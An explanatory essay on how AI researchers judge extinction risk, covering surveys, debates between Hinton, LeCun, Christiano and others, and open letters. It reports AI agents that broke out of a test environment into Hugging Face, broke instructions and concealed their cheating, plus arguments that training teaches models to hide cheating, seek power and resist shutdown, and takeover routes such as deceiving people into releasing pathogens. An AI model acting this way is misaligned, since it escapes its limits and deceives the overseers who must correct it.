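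That low drop-out rate matters because some people suspect that unworried researchers leave ESPAI when they see the word "extinction". Grace tests this by assuming the worst case. Suppose 1,000 people begin and the 50 least worried leave. The true median is then the 500th answer from the bottom, which is the 450th of the 950 that remain, or roughly the 47.5th percentile. If the least worried 5% of those who stay also skip the question, the true median is at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. In 2023, the answer at both percentiles was still 5%, so drop-out can't have produced the 5% median.

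Researchers who never started the survey are harder to account for. The invitation was about "the future of AI progress", so most of them couldn't have guessed that extinction would come up. But the invitation linked to earlier waves of the survey, and about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. The drop-out test implies that at least 55% of respondents answered 5% or more. If it was exactly 55%, and everyone who looked and left would have answered below 5%, including them would reduce the figure to 47% and bring the median below 5%.

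Her other test concerns respondents who had thought little about the subject. ESPAI asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", a group that should include nearly all professional AI safety researchers. Among people who answered "very little" or "a little", the median chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have thought little about a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of concern about it, so keen AI safety researchers can't be responsible for the 5% median.

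This test is limited because the respondents least likely to have joined out of concern also have the least developed opinions, and some of them may use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I don't know". Respondents who had thought about the subject at length presumably hold firmer views, but they are the most likely to have joined because they were worried, so every subgroup has at least one of these problems.

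The test also doesn't rule out modest selection of other kinds. Suppose exactly half of all the researchers AI Impacts invited would have answered 5% or more, and that 16.5% of them replied, compared with 13.5% of the rest. The overall response rate would be 15%, and 55% of respondents would have answered 5% or more. With the same 55% share, any larger gap in response rates would put the true median below 5%. A gap that small can't be detected from the responses alone, so the exact median is uncertain. There would still be a large group of worried researchers under much stronger selection. If they had been twice as likely to reply as the others, about 38% of the field would still have answered 5% or more.

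There is some direct evidence about why people decline to take part. Dietterich declined because he disliked the questions, a kind of selection that would inflate the result. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, declined because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people who get less email, and criticises AI Impacts for leaving out two leading conferences on AI and ethics. Grace reports that a tiny informal poll put the share of non-respondents who decline because of their opinions at around 10%, though she doubts it is that high.

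AI Impacts also found that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the overall rate, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. Correcting for their lower participation would raise the overall estimates.

O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparable tests of their survey, and the direction of any bias in it is unknown. The survey might have appealed more to researchers who were annoyed by talk of extinction and wanted to name a different worry, or to researchers preoccupied with extinction.

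### Other groups and other disasters

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in ESPAI's 2023 wave.

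Such a high median is unsurprising among people who work on these dangers. The question also didn't mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or an engineered plague. And extinction may account for only part of the 25%. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, though not necessarily bad.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as forecasters with strong records (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The panel's experts disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

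For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive, or more than 800 million, within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves by 2030. In a slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

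These figures don't directly measure existential risk. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, so the question covers disasters that ESPAI's extinction questions leave out. It excludes a peaceful but permanent loss of human control, which ESPAI includes. Each figure is also conditional on a particular scenario, so quoting the 10% alone would mislead readers who don't expect rapid progress.

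The answers depend even more on the size of the disaster. The same experts gave a median 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. A journalist could cite this one panel to report either that experts think an AI disaster is likely or that they think it is very unlikely.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a threshold between these two in late 2025. It recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote and can revise their answers. The specialists judged 24 categories of risk over three rounds. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, their average estimate of a catastrophic outcome within five years exceeded 10% for 18 categories. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. When the specialists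 assumed that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the average still exceeded 10% for five categories, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A million deaths is less than a hundredth of what the LEAP question required. The financial threshold is even easier to reach, since the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that participants may have concentrated on whichever type of harm was easiest to quantify. Some of the 10% estimates probably reflect expectations of large financial losses over the decade rather than mass deaths.

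Readers also can't add the 18 estimates together, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 estimates described the same event. For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against turning them into a single figure.

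The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. This question is much closer to ESPAI's. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60–80%. Others considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak.

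A third group of Nordic respondents said that nobody knew enough to make an estimate, so any median from such a poll would describe only those willing to guess. The three professors might also have influenced each other as colleagues, in which case their answers shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

| Who answered | What they judged | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI venue authors (1,489 answers) | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | December 2024 | 51% answered 10% or more |
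| UCL preprint authors (3,718 replies) | The one thing that most worries them about AI | June–July 2024 | 3.4% raised existential risk |
| Cybernews poll of AI researchers (103) | Biggest AI risk of the next ten years | October 2026 | 20.4% chose misalignment |
| AI safety leaders (59) | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | February 2026 | Median 25% |
| LEAP experts | Chance that an AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | May–June 2026 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
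| MIT Delphi specialists (272) | Chance of over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | Late 2025 | Mean above 10% for 18 risks |
| Nordic researchers and experts (50) | Chance that AI causes extinction or a similar loss of control before 2050 | Undated | From "low" to 60–80%, with some refusing to estimate |

The last column can't be used to rank these groups from most to least worried. The MIT specialists judged much smaller disasters than the LEAP experts did, and their results are means rather than medians, so their figures don't show that they are more alarmed. The safety leaders are probably more worried than ESPAI's respondents, but comparing 25% with ESPAI's median of 10% doesn't show by how much, because the questions cover different causes and time limits.

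It is fairer to compare different people's answers to the same question, and these can still differ widely. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 participants, brought together because they disagreed about AI, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants, all specialists in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance. The sceptical participants, most of them forecasters with strong records, gave 0.12%.

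## What separates worried researchers from unworried ones

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could endanger human civilisation, while LeCun says he isn't worried about extinction. All three helped invent the technology, so ignorance of how it works can't explain either view.

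In 2024, LeCun put the risk below 0.01% and Hinton put it at 10–20%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has estimated 99% (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Most of the dispute behind these figures concerns whether AI systems will have goals of their own, whether people could switch them off, how soon such systems will exist, and whether anyone can give a meaningful probability.

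### Goals of their own

In this debate, a system has a goal if it reliably picks actions that bring about a particular result. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, although it feels nothing about winning. The argument for concern therefore doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious.

The worried researchers' argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals lead to the same sub-goals. Suppose three AI systems have the goals of curing a disease, making money and proving theorems. Each would do better with more computing power, and none could finish its work if somebody switched it off. A system that planned well enough would have a reason to gather resources and keep itself running, even if nobody had programmed it to value its own survival.

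In an interview that appears in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, said that an out-of-control future AI could use robots to make and spread new pathogens if it judged that people were obstructing its goals. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI could be dangerous without being hostile, according to a CNN report that Scripps News republished in September 2026. If its goals were easier to achieve with more computers and it didn't care about people, it might change the world into one where people couldn't live.

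LeCun thinks this misunderstands intelligence. He sees domination as a trait that humans evolved, not a logical consequence of being intelligent, according to the summary of his views in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026). He expects future systems to pursue precise objectives within built-in guardrails.

LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't imply a love of power, but instrumental convergence requires only a goal and an ability to plan, and he hopes to build systems with both. In June 2026 he said that his company, AMI Labs, could produce systems that "can anticipate the outcome of their own actions, can plan, can reason", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). His case therefore depends on the guardrails. If engineers can specify an objective and its limits well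 enough, the system won't interfere with its off switch. Specifying them that well is the alignment problem, which LeCun regards as ordinary engineering.

Paul Christiano doubts that current methods can solve it. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any cheating that earns a high score. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that this process produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

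Christiano also thinks that such training could reward systems for undermining human control, seeking power and concealing what they do, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. The move from cheating to seeking power is another case of instrumental convergence. A system that pursues a high score has a reason to control whatever determines the score, which may include its developers' computers.

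Both sides see the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as support for their view. Christiano says OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they didn't come to see people as obstacles or try to take over completely. LeCun says the agents did exactly what their developers had asked, in a badly designed test environment full of holes. He considers such incidents entirely preventable, according to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026). Two writers who claim no expertise in AI take a middle position in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but acknowledge that the agents broke instructions and covered up their cheating.

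These accounts can be reconciled. An agent that breaks into another company to do well on a test is pursuing its assigned task, as LeCun says, but it is using means that nobody asked for, which is what worries Christiano. The incident can't show whether better engineering would be enough, because the engineering was poor. Better evidence would be whether agents still try to break out of well-built test environments, and whether they do so more or less often as they become more capable.

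### Whether people could switch them off

LeCun expects AI to become safe through gradual improvement, just as engineers have made aircraft safer by studying crashes and correcting the faults that caused them. OpenAI followed this pattern after the summer's incidents, halting training of its latest models for two weeks in August and then resuming under tighter controls. But learning from failure works only if people notice the failure and survive it. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system with a reason to avoid correction might prevent both.

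Heidy Khlaaf and Eric Xing think the physical world would stop such a system well before it caused extinction. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, points out in the same CNN report on Scripps News that nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", or disconnected from the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive.

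Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a deadly virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings must all be right, and one mistake can ruin the result. He adds that plans for chemical weapons are already online, but that laws and policing keep the weapons rare by controlling the supply of materials.

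The best reply is that people can get around most physical barriers, and an AI system might persuade or deceive them into doing so. Stuxnet, for example, got past the air gap because somebody carried it. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Russell suggests that an AI could persuade people to start a nuclear war, partly by hacking early-warning systems, without needing the launch controls. This reply weakens Khlaaf's argument more than Xing's, because a deceived scientist would still have to get the biology right.

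Russell also questions whether we should expect to know in advance how AI might cause human extinction. He says chimpanzees probably couldn't explain how humans might wipe them out. Soares likewise says the worry is an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with weapons of its own. Xing calls such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving" and says legislation needs a chain of physical evidence.

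A chess beginner can predict that a champion will beat her without predicting any of the moves, so the lack of a specific plan doesn't refute Russell. But the beginner knows that champions have beaten thousands of beginners, whereas nobody has seen humanity compete with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Russell's analogy also sets no limit on what such a system could do. If no discovery about viruses or nuclear safeguards could count against his claim, Xing is right to want more than the analogy before governments legislate.

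Khlaaf and Xing mainly dispute that AI could kill everyone. Christiano's argument is harder to answer because he warns about permanent takeover, which would be existential even if everyone survived. He says AI systems would "call the shots" in a takeover, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against the US military. He thinks AI could gain such power through hacking, persuasion, politics and robots as well as new weapons.

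To switch off a dangerous system, somebody must also notice the danger and accept the downsides of acting. Christiano doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice in time. He also fears that somebody could steal a dangerous model that a company has held back, according to excerpts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026).

Hinton is concerned about companies' incentives. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports him saying that companies have a legal duty to try to maximise shareholders' profits but no equivalent duty "to not wipe out human beings". Expertise in machine learning doesn't give Hinton or Christiano special insight into company law or management, so these arguments need support from people who study institutions.

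### How near such systems are

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting text. In early 2024 LeCun said that they "can't really reason" and can't plan anything beyond what they have been trained on (OODA Loop, *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*, 2024). In September 2026 he still said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

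LeCun's main reason is that LLMs are built around language, while data from cameras, robots and other sensors is messier and harder to predict. AMI Labs is therefore working on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next and use those predictions to choose actions. In June 2026 he told an audience that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" the following year.

Hinton replies that LLMs are quickly getting better at planning and at modelling the world, and that it is a mistake to dismiss them for failing at extremely difficult tasks, according to a talk summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Progress since 2024 supports Hinton on reasoning. Christiano says that AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science is one of the main reasons he now expects faster progress. That performance is hard to reconcile with LeCun's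 claim that LLMs can't really reason, but his claim about the physical world could still be right. LeCun also has a financial interest in that claim, since his company AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to pursue an alternative to LLMs.

Christiano expects a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research find better ways to train their successors, which will be better researchers and find further improvements. He thinks full automation could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power could slow the loop, and he considers the evidence uncertain. He forecasts that AI could fully automate the research in several months to several years, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns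 AI could 'kill' most people*.

In the November podcast, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of losing control during that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, gives his 2023 forecasts for very powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The forecasts may not refer to exactly the same level of AI, but Christiano agrees that his most obvious mistake has been underestimating the speed of progress. The size of the revision shows how uncertain such dates are, even when a specialist gives them.

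A researcher can be worried without expecting superintelligence soon. Russell says existential fears don't concern current systems, and he thinks human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two. LeCun's doubts about LLMs aren't a lasting reason to be unworried, because he hopes world models might go "all the way to human intelligence". If he is right about both technologies, people will still have to work out how to control AI, but later and with a different kind of machine. The delay would help by giving them more time to solve the problem.

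The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more general objection, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if such improvement continues, later models will exceed human intelligence. Neither writer is a machine learning researcher. Alexander's answer counters the claim that AI can't overtake people in general ability, but it doesn't remove the need for experiments, which may take time however clever the experimenter is. The need for experiments is also the strongest part of Xing's argument about viruses.

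### Whether a probability can be given at all

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". Khlaaf similarly argues that a claim is scientific only if evidence could prove it wrong.

Christiano agrees with much of this. He says that nobody has a quantitative model of AI takeover, or a set of similar past events from which to estimate how likely it is, so any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". His own estimate is that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

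A subjective number can still be useful, because "a coin flip" describes Christiano's opinion more clearly than "high risk" does. But people may mistake the number for a measurement. The objection also applies to very low estimates, since LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is based on no better model or set of past cases.

Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability is harder to meet. A prediction of extinction within ten years cannot be proven false until the ten years have passed, and if it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. But researchers can already test some steps in the argument, such as whether models learn to hide cheating when training penalises it and whether automated research speeds up progress. Khlaaf's criticism is therefore much stronger against Soares's claim that a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination than against Christiano's claims about training.

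Breaking an estimate into parts can also show where people disagree. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. His reasoning included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Someone who gave human-level AI a 10% chance over the same period, but otherwise agreed with him, would arrive at about 4%.

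Hinton said in 2024 that his own reasoning put the risk above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Averaging the lower figure with his critics' estimates therefore counts some of the critics' opinions twice.

Christiano has become much more worried about the near future, although his 2023 and 2026 estimates are both about 50%. The 2023 estimate was the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, in any way, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of AI takeover at only about 20% then. The 2026 estimate is for takeover alone, but it assumes that developers move as fast as possible.

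People who agreed on the probability might still disagree about how much harm raising the alarm does. LeCun calls talk of extinction "extremely destructive" and says it has made some high-school students depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He worries more about regulatory capture, where dominant companies influence the rules to keep out smaller rivals, and has called capture and centralised control of AI "the biggest danger", according to TVW.

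Bengio and LeCun both fear concentrated power, but they disagree about whether strict regulation would reduce that danger or make it worse. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio said in April 2026 that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, highlighted the problem, and he wants a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Field's survey of 111 researchers

Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, and asked for their views on standard arguments about existential risk. Severin Field later transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the most common objections into nine statements. Field then emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part.

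The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field gives average ratings for each group, but gives the percentage who agreed for the whole sample only.

| Statement | Agreed (all) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
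|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
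| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups in this sample gave fairly similar answers about whether self-preservation drives will emerge. They differed much more about whether people can always turn AI off, whether existing methods can produce AGI and whether AGI is too far away to worry about. Safety researchers had more doubts about human control and expected AGI sooner.

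However, the averages in the safety column appear to come from only seven researchers, since every one is a multiple of one-seventh. If one of them had moved from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the group's average would have risen by 0.57. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the study, so their views may be typical of that fellowship but not of safety researchers in general.

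"Worried" and "unworried" are crude labels. Overall, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. A researcher can reasonably think that a danger deserves serious work and that some people exaggerate it.

Field identifies two clusters of beliefs, the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives. People who expected AI to be a controllable tool without its own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. They tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" perspective expected AI to develop self-preservation drives and thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

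These are clusters of answers, so they don't show that researchers form two separate camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many researchers could hold mixed views. In the much larger survey by Bao and colleagues, two-fifths of AI scientists were ambivalent.

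### Whether unfamiliarity explains a lack of concern

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts, including instrumental convergence, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many respondents knew about instrumental convergence. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the main text 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. A table puts 63% in the two lowest categories, "never heard of it" and "heard of it", and the remaining 16% presumably knew a little. At least 37% must therefore have heard of the concept, so the abstract understates familiarity.

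Most respondents still knew little about it, but people can know an idea without knowing its name. For example, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data, although much of machine learning works this way. Similarly, 51% expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, which are part of the idea of instrumental convergence. Since 63% were unfamiliar with that term, at least 14% must have accepted this part of the idea without knowing its name.

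Familiarity with AI safety concepts was associated with more concern. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. People familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to see catastrophic risks as overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

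The safety researchers may explain part of the difference over turning AI off. If the percentages refer to all 111 respondents, about 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them thought that people can always turn AI off. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed. If all seven were among the 26, then about four of the other 19 (21%) agreed. That is still well below 41%, but with only 19 people, chance could account for much of the remaining difference.

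Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that learning about safety research makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and an interest in the distant future could lead someone both to read and to worry. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, but that doesn't show that ignorance of how AI works causes worry either. ESPAI's far larger sample also gives Field's explanation little support, since respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate of extinction risk as everyone else.

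An experiment within Field's survey tested the explanation more directly. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt from Russell on alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, used for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

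Field takes this as a sign that researchers' worldviews are hard to change. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a text for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for knowing a research literature. Respondents rated Russell's text most favourably, which fits Gates's earlier observation that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers.

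Gates's interviews are evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments does not fully explain researchers' scepticism. Gates presented the standard arguments before asking for a response, and the researchers still raised enough objections to supply Field's survey. At least some of the sceptics had heard the case for concern and found it unconvincing.

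## Open letters, public warnings and resignations

Researchers who sign an open letter attach their names to an opinion, and the few who resign over it also give up a salary. Survey respondents answer in private and risk very little. Signing or resigning can show how strongly a researcher holds a belief, but people often mistake these acts for a measure of how many researchers share it.

### What the letters asked for

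| Date | Statement | What the signatories wanted | How many signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on research priorities | Research on gaining AI's benefits and avoiding its pitfalls | Over 150 at first |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | More than 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Hundreds, including over 100 AI professors |
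| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | More than 50,000 |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for developing ways to slow AI progress | 1,134 at launch |
| October 2026 | Letter on containment | Isolation of AI models that can launch cyberattacks | More than 400 |

The Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, drafted the 2015 letter and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and the founders of DeepMind all signed. The letter called for research into AI's pitfalls, which almost anyone in the field could support. Max Tegmark of MIT used it to look for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who didn't. Oren Etzioni signed although he thought one-sided media coverage of the risks was damaging the field's reputation, so a signature isn't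 evidence that the signer feared extinction.

Eight years later, the institute published a much more demanding letter, which called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The reasons it gave included propaganda and mass automation as well as loss of control, so a person could sign without thinking about extinction. Most of the 30,000 signatories weren't training such systems, and the companies that were training them continued.

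People objected to the letter for such different reasons that we can infer very little about someone's views on AI risk from the fact that they didn't sign it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, thought the letter promoted a science-fiction scenario over present harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea that misaligned AI could kill everyone, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite pause.

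Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since given another reason for rejecting the pause proposed in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers could have done little with the extra time, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but a pause might still have given governments time to write rules.

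In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. The statement is better evidence of belief than the two earlier letters because it is explicitly about extinction. But it gives no probability, so a researcher who put the risk at 1% could consistently sign it. It also doesn't require anyone to take any particular action.

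By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute was calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that over 50,000 people had endorsed the ban. The newsletter describes them as a bipartisan coalition, so the total is weak evidence of what researchers think. The same is true of support for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include a teachers' union, an actors' union and Christian organisations.

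Everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, by contrast, worked at an AI company. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One reason for asking a government is the fear that a country that pauses alone will lose its lead to China. Some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side can check that the other is keeping its promises (Fortune, 2026).

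The requests have become stronger within each group of authors, though not steadily overall, since *Pacing the Frontier* is milder than the pause letter of three years earlier. The Future of Life Institute first asked for research, then a temporary pause, then a prohibition. People inside the companies started later and have gone less far, from calling it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction to asking for a way to slow down. Some individuals have moved further. Krueger, who proposed the mild 2023 statement, now says "We need to stop AI now", according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*.

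### What a signature can and can't show

Signatories select themselves and nobody counts the people who refuse, so a list of names doesn't show what share of those approached signed. More than 100 AI professors signed the Statement on AI Risk, which would be a large majority if the organisers had approached 150 professors, but about 2% if they had approached 5,000.

*Pacing the Frontier* is unusual because its signatories come from a few companies of roughly known size. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

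| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The 96% of employees who didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily disagree with it. Some may never have seen it, and others may have agreed but preferred to stay out of politics. Many employees also don't do research, and neither do some of the signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, includes a recruiter and an account executive. Nobody has published the real proportions, but if researchers made up a fifth of all employees and four-fifths of the signatories, about 17% of researchers would have signed.

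*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If the sample was sound, that figure would show how common the opinion is much better than a count of 1,134 signatures, because a survey also records the people who disagree. Surveys can still be skewed by non-response.

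The number of signatures also depends on the wording. Zvi supports *Pacing the Frontier* and praises its organisers for saying as much as they could without losing important signatories. They avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown", left the existential threat implicit and asked only for preparation, so people could sign without accepting any particular view of the risk. Nate Soares, who is much more pessimistic, complains that "emerging risks" could refer to today's hacking incidents or to machines that replace humanity.

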